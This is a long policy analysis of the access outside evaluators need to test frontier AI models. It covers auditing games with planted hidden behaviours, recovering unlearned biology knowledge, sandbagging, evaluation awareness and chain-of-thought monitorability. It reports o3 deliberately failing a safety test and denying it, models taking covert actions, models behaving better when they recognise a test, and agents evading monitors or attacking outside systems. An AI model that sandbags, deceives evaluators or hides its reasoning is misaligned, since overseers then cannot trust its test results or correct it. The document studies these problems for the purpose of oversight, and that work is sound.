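The averages hide large differences between behaviours. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one model in this group, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat, 8 with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with prefilling. No white-box tool helped to expose models' favouritism towards Anthropic, but user persona sampling exposed it in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the models kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

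Anyone with white-box access can also use the black-box tools, so the AuditBench result doesn't mean that evaluators are better off without the weights. The extra access added little for this particular agent, which often had good evidence and failed to use it. When it audited a model that cheats on programming tests, for example, the autoencoder pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A human specialist might have got further.

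The depth of access hardly mattered on the hardest targets, which were the models that had learned their behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Prefilling, user persona sampling and text completion all require control over the raw text that the model continues. An ordinary chat interface doesn't give evaluators that control, because it puts their words in the user's message and returns the assistant's reply. AL1's list of five items doesn't mention raw-text control, so a developer could provide everything on the list and leave the evaluator with the tool that succeeded 35.5% of the time. Raw-text control would be easy to add because it exposes no weights or activations.

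### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues had already found much the same pattern with simpler secrets in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). They trained one model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, a second to obey an encoded instruction without revealing it, and a third to tailor its advice to a user of one sex while denying that it knew the user's sex. A smaller AI model then had to guess the secret from a single exchange and any information a given technique added.

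When the auditor asked for the secret outright, prefilling and user persona sampling led the auditor to the right answer more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's sex. The result for sex is less impressive than it sounds, because a random guess would be right half the time. White-box techniques also beat the baseline on these two secrets, but by less. Almost nothing worked on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language while prefilling the answer improved the results.

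Cywiński and colleagues have a good explanation for the weakness of the white-box techniques. A model can refuse a direct question without processing the secret internally, in which case its activations contain no trace of it. An evaluator with full access still has to ask a question that makes the model use the secret.

They also found that such a comparison can easily go wrong. In an earlier draft, they trained two of the models almost entirely on material related to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret whatever the subject, which made white-box techniques look unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The advantage disappeared when they mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data.

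### Changing the model instead of the question

Deeper access helped auditors much more when they could train the model. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, studied unlearning, in which a developer trains a model to forget a dangerous subject. They used eight methods to make 65 versions of a small Llama model that had supposedly forgotten hazardous biology. Then they tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that change the prompt and six that tamper with the model's weights or activations.

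The table gives the share of multiple-choice biology questions that some of these versions answered correctly. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Unlearning method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
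| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who could only change the prompt would have concluded that representation rerouting had worked. Fine-tuning restored nearly all of the knowledge within 16 training steps, using 128 examples or fewer. The last method resisted fine-tuning better, but it impaired the model's ability to write fluently.

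The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. UK AISI then supplied its own prompt attack, which it kept secret from the researchers not affiliated with the institute. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 versions.

The gap would probably be wider for an AL1 evaluator. Two of the five prompt attacks use gradients to choose the words, and a third uses the model's own probabilities, so AL1 access allows only the remaining two. Fine-tuning would close the gap, and it doesn't require the evaluator to see inside the model. A helpful-only model wouldn't close it if that model had been through the same unlearning.

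If customers can only send prompts, a fine-tuning test overstates what they can get out of the model. A cautious evaluator may want that safety margin, but fine-tuning doesn't set a true upper limit, since UK AISI's prompts did better than fine-tuning on five versions. Prompt attacks were also fairly informative on their own. When Che and colleagues used four attacks at a time to predict the worst result that any prompt attack would achieve, the correlation was 0.77 with prompt attacks alone and 0.83 when the four included tampering attacks. All of these results come from one family of small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

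### Sandbagging

Sandbagging can lead a developer to release a model with too few safeguards. Cywiński and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety test and then denied it. A model may also sandbag without any plan, for instance if the developer tried to remove a capability but only hid it.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that evaluators could not reliably tell sandbagging models from harmless ones, but that brief training on the test task brought out the hidden ability. This agrees with the unlearning experiments. When evaluators suspect a hidden capability, fine-tuning the model is more useful than asking cleverer questions or examining its activations.

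### How planted behaviours differ from natural ones

Nobody knows whether a behaviour that arises by accident in training would be easier or harder to find than a planted one. Planted behaviours come from a short, narrow course of extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small and readable part of the model, which would favour white-box tools. A behaviour that emerged over months of ordinary training might be spread across much more of the model.

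Other features of the games make the auditor's job harder than it may be in practice. Researchers train their models not to confess, which few developers would do. Taylor and colleagues trained models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it and their chains of thought would reveal nothing. A model that failed a test deliberately, without being trained to, might have to reason about it in writing. But it might also adapt to whatever the evaluator tried, which models trained to underperform don't do.

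The auditors also know more than a real evaluator would, since every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the ten guesses they get are generous. AuditBench includes no clean models, so it can't measure how often the agent would wrongly report a planted behaviour in one. The games also include nothing as hard to detect as the cryptographic backdoors that no query can expose.

The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the tools would work on a commercial model. Even the ranking of the tools changed with how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target models, and they warn against trusting a tool because it worked on one kind of target. The finding that carries over best is that even the best tool in AuditBench often failed. It did so in 42% of attempts on models known to have hidden behaviour, so a report that "we found no hidden behaviour" deserves little weight,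 whether the evaluator had AL1 access or the model's weights.

### Models that know they are in a test

A model can mislead an evaluator without hiding anything if it behaves better when it recognises a test, as drivers do when they see a police car. Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from real use. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo Research raised it as a possible reason for Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception.

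The best evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested comes from an experiment that Apollo Research ran with OpenAI. The researchers measured how often o3 took covert actions, in which a model misbehaves and conceals it. When they removed reasoning about being in a test from o3's chain of thought, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026). When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

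The rate moved in the expected direction both times, which makes it less likely that editing the model's reasoning changed its behaviour for reasons other than its awareness of the test, such as the edited text reading oddly. The two experiments presumably began with different sets of runs, because their starting rates are so far apart. The larger rise therefore doesn't show that removing awareness has a stronger effect than adding it.

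o3 wrote down its suspicions, but other models may not. Anthropic devotes part of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, to awareness that the model doesn't express. It looked for this with probes and with an "activation verbaliser", a model that translates activations into sentences. Apollo Research gives the result as 6.5% unspoken awareness against 0.8% spoken.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a web page of notes on the system card, reports how often Anthropic detected awareness of being tested in individual turns of its test conversations. Anthropic detected no awareness in 83.0% of turns, unspoken awareness only in 6.5%, spoken awareness only in 0.8%, and both in 0.3%. The other 9.4% were unclear.

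On these figures, somebody who read only the model's words would have noticed awareness in 1.1% of turns and missed it in another 6.5%. The 6.5% is best read as a rough minimum, because the internal tools also missed many cases. They clearly detected awareness in only about a quarter of the turns in which the model said it was in a test (0.3% of all turns). With a related technique, Anthropic later found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time.

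Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the same gap between activations and answers in six open-weight models. They used a probe on each model's activations to score how test-like prompts appeared, comparing real users' messages with questions from an honesty benchmark. Given a random prompt of each kind, the probe at each model's best layer scored the benchmark question as more test-like over 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's benchmark answers contained no hint that it suspected a test. The models were barely more likely to voice suspicion on prompts that the probe scored as more test-like.

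A score of 70% is modest, and benchmark questions differ from users' messages in style as well as purpose, so the probe may have partly detected style. Heidari and colleagues also measured what the models said about being tested, not whether they behaved better, so their results don't show that the models changed their behaviour because they recognised a test. The results do support the claim that a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it is unaware of one.

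### How much awareness spoils a result

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume models' awareness of being tested is "always present" and materially affects every black-box result. Apollo specialises in testing for deception and is among the evaluators that would benefit from deeper access, but its argument still deserves an answer on its merits.

When a test for deception, sabotage or rule-breaking comes back clean, it is sensible to presume that the model may have recognised the test. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and normally otherwise. If it recognises 17% of the runs (the Mythos Preview figure, counting every unclear case and treating turns as runs), only 249 of 300 clean runs are evidence of its normal behaviour. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 1.2%, which hardly matters. If it recognises 95% of the runs, only 15 are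 evidence of its normal behaviour, and the bound rises to 18%.

Some kinds of test are easier for a model to recognise than others. To find out whether a model will sabotage its developer, for example, an evaluator has to give it an opportunity, and a convenient opportunity for sabotage looks staged. A model may therefore be most likely to recognise the tests of its worst behaviour, and if so, the average recognition rate across all kinds of test will understate the problem.

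Apollo's presumption is too broad to apply to every black-box result, though. A failure that the evaluator saw still counts, even if the model knew it was being tested. Even with its reasoning about tests intact, o3 acted covertly 13.2% of the time, so 50 runs would almost certainly have shown covert action at least once. The evaluator would have underestimated the rate by nearly half but would still have known that the model was not safe to trust.

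Awareness of being tested also affects what a model is inclined to do more than what it can do. If the chatbot writes a working recipe for a nerve agent, it has the knowledge, whether or not it recognised the question as a test. If it gets the answer wrong, awareness matters only if the model would fail on purpose. That is possible, as o3's behaviour on the fictional safety test suggests, but the model would need a reason to fail as well as recognising the test. METR found no clear evidence of deliberate failure in GPT-5. An evaluator can reasonably presume that awareness affected a clean result on an honesty test, but ask for some sign of deliberate failure before discarding a low chemistry score.

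White-box access does not solve the problem by itself either. An evaluator who reads the activations may learn that the model recognised the test but still won't know what it would have done if it hadn't. To find out, somebody has to change how the model represents its situation. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by suppressing the internal signals of test awareness, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common. Apollo wants developers with such a tool to offer outside evaluators an equivalent.

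Apollo says every evaluator needs at least the raw chain of thought, a version of the model with reduced safeguards, and fine-tuning. AL1 provides the first two. It doesn't provide activations, which Apollo would add by default wherever an evaluator can reasonably suspect that the model recognises the test or is sandbagging. The o3 experiment required editing the model's reasoning and letting the model continue from there, but not fine-tuning or activations. The best tools in AuditBench depended on the same control over raw text.

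### Making tests look real

Evaluators can try to build tests that a model can't tell from real work. AL1 helps because the evaluator receives the system prompt and the list of tools, and can copy the setting in which customers will use the model. Tlaie and Farrell point out that the same model can behave very differently in different products, so an evaluator may have to copy several settings.

Realistic tests of dangerous behaviour can put outsiders at risk. UK AISI's July tests were convincing because they ran on the real internet, but this also exposed outsiders to attack. Its later simulation protected outsiders but gave GPT-6 Astra signs that the environment wasn't real.

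An evaluator also needs a way to check that a test was realistic enough. If a model's output doesn't mention being tested, an AL1 evaluator can't tell whether the model failed to recognise the test or recognised it without mentioning it. Comparing versions of a test offers a partial check. If the model behaves equally well in an obviously artificial test and in one built from a real working day, recognising the test probably has little effect on its behaviour. If it behaves worse as the test becomes more realistic, the evaluator has found that effect without access to the model's internals.

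### Reading the chain of thought

An AL1 evaluator's main defence is the raw chain of thought, which can at least show that a test is invalid. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model's reasoning so often included statements that it was being evaluated. Without the reasoning text, that evaluator might have reported that the model was well behaved.

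Monitoring a model's chain of thought is a defence only while the model writes down what matters. In September 2026, OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor its chain of thought compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra scored significantly lower on monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of output. A year earlier, OpenAI researchers had co-written a paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

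OpenAI says that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It says the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them, and that it has seen no sign of the model hiding messages in innocent-looking text. OpenAI thinks the risk may be confined mostly to tasks that need little reasoning. This is plausible, because a model can do a simple task without writing much down. But deciding to behave well because a situation looks like a test may also be a simple task.

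Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass intermediate results through the same layers several times before the model writes a word, so more of its work can happen without appearing in its written reasoning. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about competitors who might take the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

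Astra's reasoning still has some value to an evaluator. In UK AISI's supply-chain test, it showed that the model had doubted an approval before acting on it, which nobody could have learned from its actions alone. But reasoning that shows no sign of a problem is weaker evidence when it comes from Astra than when it comes from Sol. AL1 provides the reasoning text for both models, so the same access gives less assurance about Astra, the newer model.

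### Watching the model after release

Monitoring a model after release avoids the problem of staged tests, because the work is real. It can also show how well the tests predicted real behaviour. If a model cut corners in 1% of test runs and does so in 3% of real sessions, evaluators know roughly how much to distrust the next set of tests.

Whether monitoring after release is enough depends on the harm. A developer can find and correct a tendency to flatter users after release with little harm done, but a model that sabotages a power company's software may do its damage on the first attempt. Monitoring also works best for common, visible behaviour, so it is less likely to catch hidden behaviour, which is rare and hard to see.

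AL1 covers testing before release and doesn't give outside evaluators records of customers' sessions. The developer keeps those, so outsiders again have to take its word for what happened. OpenAI promised extra monitoring of Astra's chain of thought to catch misaligned actions quickly, but its own tests had just found that the chain of thought was harder to monitor.

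## The argument that lighter access can be enough

AL1 testing can miss rare failures, backdoors, suppressed knowledge and bad behaviour by a model that recognises the test. It could still be the right choice for some releases. Charnock and colleagues suggest that it might suit minor updates and models of low systemic risk, but they don't spell out the reasoning. A defender of their suggestion needs five premises:

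1. Earlier evidence already limits how dangerous the release could be.
2. Black-box tests would detect the changes that matter.
3. The model doesn't distort those tests.
4. If the tests miss a problem, somebody will notice it and reverse it in time.
5. Deeper access would cost more than it would reveal.

Premises 1 to 4 are reasons to think that AL1 gives enough confidence in a release. Premise 5 only compares AL1 with deeper access. If deeper access would waste money because it would also miss the problem, AL1 isn't enough either.

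### Four reasons for confidence

Evaluators usually already know something about the system they are testing. Suppose an evaluator fine-tuned last year's version of a chatbot, tested it for two months and found that its knowledge of chemistry was far too limited to help anyone make a weapon. The company then trains it for a few more days on customer-service conversations. The earlier result makes it very unlikely that the updated chatbot can design a nerve agent.

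But the earlier evidence is about a different model. UK AISI saw no completed supply-chain attacks from GPT-5.5, while GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs. Anyone who had relied on GPT-5.5's clean record would have badly misjudged Astra. A defender of the argument can reply that Astra should not count as a minor update, and that earlier evidence only has to set an upper limit with a wide margin. This reply is good if the earlier model fell far short of the dangerous level in a thorough test. It also means that AL1 works best as a follow-up to deeper access that someone had earlier.

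Black-box tests are good at detecting some changes between versions of a model. An evaluator can send the same 3,000 dangerous questions to the old and new versions and compare the answers. If the refusal rate has dropped from 99% to 95%, the comparison will almost certainly show it. But if a failure that used to happen once in a million prompts now happens once in 100,000, the evaluator has only a 3% chance of seeing it even once.

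Suppressed knowledge is a more serious difficulty. In the unlearning experiments by Che and colleagues, some models seemed to have forgotten hazardous biology until the researchers fine-tuned them. An update that hid knowledge this way would look like a safety improvement at AL1. The defender can answer that hidden knowledge does no harm if customers can't reach it. That answer works for a model customers can only prompt, but not for one they can fine-tune or download.

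This argument assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere, which an AL1 evaluator can't easily check. The assumption is reasonable when the model is weak and the question is about capability, because the model would have to fail on purpose to mislead the evaluator. When the model is strong and the question is about sabotage, the evaluator needs some positive evidence that the model behaved normally during the test.

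If the tests miss something, the company may be able to undo the damage. Charnock and colleagues list staged roll-out and roll-back among the safeguards a developer might disclose. A company could give the update to a few customers, watch for problems and restore the old version if necessary. This should be enough if the update turns out to flatter people or write sloppy code. It isn't enough if a customer already has a recipe for a nerve agent, or if the company has published the model's weights, which nobody can recall. This argument for lighter access can therefore cover only closed models and harms that build up slowly. Even then, outsiders have to trust the company to notice problems, since it holds the records.

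### When deeper access pays

A simple rule makes the claim about cost more precise. Deeper access pays when

p × L × (d2 − d1) > C

Here p is the chance that the release has a serious problem, L is the loss if testing doesn't catch it, d1 and d2 are the chances that shallow and deep testing would catch it, and C is the extra cost of deeper access. The left-hand side is the average loss that deeper access would prevent, provided the company fixes whatever the evaluators find.

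Suppose that one release in a thousand has a serious problem, that the problem would cost $100 million, and that deeper access raises the chance of detection from 50% to 80%. All figures in this example are invented. Deeper access is worth 0.001 × $100 million × 0.3 = $30,000. If it costs an extra $200,000, AL1 is the better choice. If the problem would cost $1 billion, deeper access is worth $300,000 and becomes the better choice.

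| Situation (all figures invented) | p | L | d2 − d1 | Benefit | C | Does deeper access pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller loss | 0.1% | $100 million | 0.3 | $30,000 | $200,000 | No |
| Larger loss | 0.1% | $1 billion | 0.3 | $300,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Larger loss, but the company averts 80% of it after release | 0.1% | $200 million | 0.3 | $60,000 | $200,000 | No |
| Larger loss, but deeper tools rarely help | 0.1% | $1 billion | 0.02 | $20,000 | $200,000 | No |
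| Smaller loss, but deeper access is cheap | 0.1% | $100 million | 0.3 | $30,000 | $20,000 | Yes |

Deeper tools may realistically offer little help in some cases. On the hardest models in AuditBench, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. In such cases, AL1 compares well with deeper access only because deeper testing is poor too, so the company should consider delaying or restricting the release rather than treating an AL1 result as reassuring.

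These numbers are uncertain. A tenfold change in L reversed the decision, and estimates of p for a new model could easily be wrong by as much. The value of d2 is uncertain too, because outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models as of January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues. The rule is still useful for finding the break-even point. With a $100 million loss, a detection gain of 0.3 and a cost of $200,000, deeper access is worth its cost if p is above about 0.67%. An evaluator who can't estimate p may still be able to judge whether it is above or below that.

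The result also depends on who does the calculation, because the company pays most of C while the public may bear most of L. A company that would bear only a tenth of a $1 billion loss will enter $100 million for L and refuse access that the public would want it to grant. The company's estimate therefore shouldn't be the only basis for the decision.

The rule leaves out some benefits of deeper access, including fewer false alarms and greater public trust. These benefits hardly matter for a catastrophe. With a loss of $100 billion, even a detection gain of 0.02 is worth $2 million.

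### Premises that fail together

Earlier evidence, tests and monitoring give less protection together if they tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose that 1% of updates have a certain flaw, that tests miss it half the time, and that monitoring after release misses it one time in five (also invented figures). If the misses are unrelated, one update in 1,000 will have a flaw that escapes both. But the tests may have missed the flaw because the model behaves well whenever its inputs suggest that it is being watched. Monitoring may then miss it for the same reason, which would bring the figure close to one in 200.

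A model like that undermines premises 1 to 4. It distorts the tests, so they no longer detect the changes that matter. Its predecessor may have done the same, which weakens the earlier evidence, and the problem may go unnoticed after release. It also makes deeper access more valuable, if the deeper tools can find the behaviour.

Irreversible harms are often large, so the case for lighter access tends to fail on both reversibility and cost when a release could help someone make a nerve agent. It fails for two other reasons when customers can fine-tune the model. Prompts alone don't show what customers could do with it, and the company can't claim that fine-tuning access for evaluators would be expensive, because it already sells that access.

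The argument for AL1 is therefore strongest for a weak, closed model that customers can't fine-tune, and whose likely faults are common, visible and easy to fix.

### What deeper access costs

C includes the risk of leaking design details. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with access to token probabilities may be able to work out parts of a model's architecture, such as the width of its internal layers. Access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reconstruct some of the model's parameters and, in the worst case, to steal the weights. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

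An evaluator who tests a model thoroughly, by fine-tuning it and studying its filters, will collect ways to defeat its safeguards that would help attackers if they leaked. A dishonest evaluator could also misuse an unfiltered model. But a company that grants AL1 has already accepted most of that risk, so only the additional risk from fine-tuning belongs in C.

The demand on staff time is more certain. Somebody has to set up the access, supervise it and answer questions, and the people who know how may be busy with the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation, and using common standards so that the two sides spend less time negotiating.

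Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) compare the security risks of different kinds of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the think tank RUSI that draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They rate a risk as high if the access is a primary means of attack and the attack would be much harder without it, medium if the access helps substantially, and low if it helps only indirectly. The table shows part of their access–risk matrix, with a dash where they consider a risk not applicable.

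| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding its capabilities | Tampering with the model | Jailbreaks | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries and reading outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
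| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access, but that no kind is free of risk. Someone who can only query a model could still train a copy on its answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models.

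These ratings can't be used directly for C because they describe how much a kind of access would help an attacker, not how likely an evaluator is to attack or what the attack would cost. None of the report's examples involves an evaluator who stole a closed model. The closest is the leak of LLaMA. Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and somebody then published all of it, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

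The labels can also be misleading because papers define them differently. Charnock and colleagues include the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in AL1. Hurel and colleagues borrow the names AL1, AL2 and AL3 for RUSI's version, but put both items in AL2. A company that follows RUSI's version could therefore give evaluators much less access and still call it AL1.

### Cheaper ways to give deeper access

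Meta gave researchers copies of LLaMA, but a company can allow deep testing through a controlled interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. A determined evaluator might still infer some design details from the results. Companies can reduce that risk by limiting and logging requests. Charnock and colleagues also recommend accounts that expire automatically and, for sensitive documents, reading rooms on the company's premises. Companies in other industries already use such measures with outside inspectors.

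When an evaluator tests a model through an interface on the company's servers, the company may see the test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne make this point in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), and criticize many proposals for secure access for protecting only the developer's secrets. If the questions end up in training data, even by accident, the next model may pass the test without being any safer.

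A secure enclave can protect both the company's weights and the evaluator's questions. It is a processor that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The enclave first produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and the company and the evaluator each check that fingerprint against the software they agreed on. The company then sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down. Neither side sees the other's secrets unless the software has a flaw, the chip's secret keys leak, or the chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider collude.

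*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an early trial with UK AISI and Anthropic, in which the evaluation took less than two hours once everything was in place. The trial used only GPT-2, which was years out of date, and five rows of test data. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising technical solution but did not know whether they could handle models with billions of parameters.

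The technology has since advanced. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model, in an enclave with one Nvidia H100 chip. The questions came from a private safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. AVERI, a nonprofit, encrypted the questions and graded the answers. According to the paper, the method added less than 5% to the computing required. Legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

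The evaluators still had to trust Google. They couldn't inspect all of its code, outsiders couldn't exactly reproduce the operating system, and Google's own service verified the fingerprint. Half of the researchers also work for Google. Trask and colleagues tested the model only with questions and answers, so they showed that an enclave can keep a black-box test secret, but not that it can support white-box inspection of a leading model. Larger models will need many linked enclaves, which the researchers have not yet tried.

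Even so, companies will be able to justify AL1 on grounds of cost for fewer releases as better interfaces make deeper access cheaper. If an interface cuts C from $200,000 to $20,000, deeper access is worth paying for even when the loss would be only $100 million.

### Should access depend on risk?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model is near or past a capability threshold. A threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which a company's policy calls for extra safeguards. For models far from one, the Forum thinks "targeted confirmation may be sufficient". It also wants companies to give assessors only the minimum information necessary.

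This is weaker support for AL1 than it seems. The Forum uses "confirmation" to mean checking the company's own tests, either by rerunning them or by reviewing their design and reasoning. An assessor needs the original prompts, scoring rules and methods to do that, but AL1 provides only assertions about internal tests. Those same tests are also usually the basis for judging how far the model is from the threshold. If they wrongly place it far away, the company will ask for a light check of a model that needs closer scrutiny.

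Under the EU Code's principle of proportionality, signatories should also scrutinise a model in proportion to its systemic risk, which allows lighter testing when the risk is lower. But signatories are still expected to use state-of-the-art measures in many cases, so they can use proportionality to justify choosing the lighter of two adequate tests, not to excuse an inadequate one.

Others think evaluators should have the same access as the company's own staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points to the attack on Hugging Face in July. The problem arose well before release, so no test of a finished model could have caught it. Apollo adds that many risks depend on how a company monitors and controls its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts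 and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He has since proposed, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that AI legislation require embedded evaluators.

Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the outcome. But the Hugging Face example is a good one, because it shows that the argument for AL1 assumes the danger begins when customers get the model. AL1 testing of a minor update reveals very little about what a company's agents are doing on its own servers.

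Not every outside tester needs an employee's access. A chemist who grades a chatbot's answers can do the job without it. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio does narrow reviews in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Embedded evaluators weaken the argument from cost. METR's team at Anthropic already has access, so for examining one more minor update, C may be little more than a few days of the team's time.

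## When an update counts as minor

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates but don't say how to measure an update's size. The measure matters because light testing of an update relies on earlier evidence about the previous version, and that evidence carries over only if the two versions are alike in the ways that affect the risk. The amount of retraining is not a reliable guide to this. A company can make a chatbot more dangerous without changing any of its weights, for instance by giving it a web browser and permission to send email, while a month of retraining may only make it more polite.

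### Four ways to measure a change

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is easy to count, though only the company has the records. Anthropic and Google both relied on it in early versions of their safety policies. Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, a model needed a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google's 2024 framework aimed for a new evaluation after every sixfold increase or every three months of fine-tuning progress. One reason to distrust this measure, given in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before.

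Benchmark scores measure the result of training, not the effort that went into it. An AL1 evaluator can ask the old and new versions the same questions and compare the scores. But a biology benchmark won't show that a model has started to flatter its users.

Comparing behaviour directly gets closer to what people care about. The evaluator can check how often each version refuses a weapons question, agrees with a bad plan or goes beyond its instructions, but it is hard to know which behaviours to compare.

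The last measure is what the deployed system is allowed to do, including which tools it can use, what data it can read, how long it can run unattended and whether customers can fine-tune it. Giving an unchanged model access to a bank account is a large update by this measure, even though it adds no training compute.

| Measure | Who can check it | A change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The company | A short fine-tune that changes behaviour broadly |
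| Benchmark scores | An AL1 evaluator | Flattery, or gains beyond the hardest questions |
| Behaviour | An AL1 evaluator who thinks of the right behaviour | Rare behaviour, or behaviour that needs a trigger |
| Permissions | An AL1 evaluator, from the list of tools and permissions | Any change to the model itself |

A company that can choose how to measure an update can make almost any update look minor. It is safer to call an update minor only if it is small by all four measures.

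### What prompts a new assessment

Anthropic and Google have both replaced their compute thresholds with judgement. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic decides whether an update meets that standard, and one that doesn't can wait up to six months for a new Risk Report.

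The regular schedule at least limits how long small changes can accumulate, but its deadlines can leave too little time for evaluation. Anthropic (2026) says it once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its staff wanted more time for elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

Neither the schedule nor the separate analysis guarantees that outsiders will test an update. Anthropic commits to an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version is heavily redacted, or if the trust that helps oversee the company requests one. Even then, the reviewers examine the report and don't have to test the model.

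OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability, and to major changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. The first criterion is somewhat circular, since somebody has to test an update to discover that its gains were unexpected. OpenAI therefore runs tests that take few resources to repeat for frequent releases, and occasionally does deeper studies to check that those tests still work.

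The other document is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. Models within the framework's scope go through a set of these repeatable tests before deployment. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a new risk tier, and weighs other evidence, such as expert red-teaming and third-party evaluations, before deciding whether it has. These rules may not last. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because its models were approaching or reaching that framework's critical thresholds (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

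The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a further risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. A version that behaves worse but performs no better might meet neither condition.

The EU Code requires a signatory to explain to the AI Office, in a Model Report, why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would fail. Under Measure 7.6, the signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. If the cause is a deliberate change that the signatory plans to put on the market, it must finish a full risk assessment before doing so.

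The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer and changes in how people use the model. They also include better test methods, and serious incidents or near misses involving the model "or a similar model". The glossary doesn't limit similar models to those of the same company, so when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a competitor with comparable agents might have had reason to reopen its own report.

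This approach is better than a fixed compute threshold because the trigger depends on what made the old version safe. If a company released its chatbot because the chatbot had too little knowledge of chemistry to be dangerous, training that adds this knowledge is a reason to reassess it, however short the training run. If the company relied on a filter, replacing the filter is also a reason to reassess. The approach works less well when the company's original explanation was vague, because it is then hard to tell which changes would undermine that explanation.

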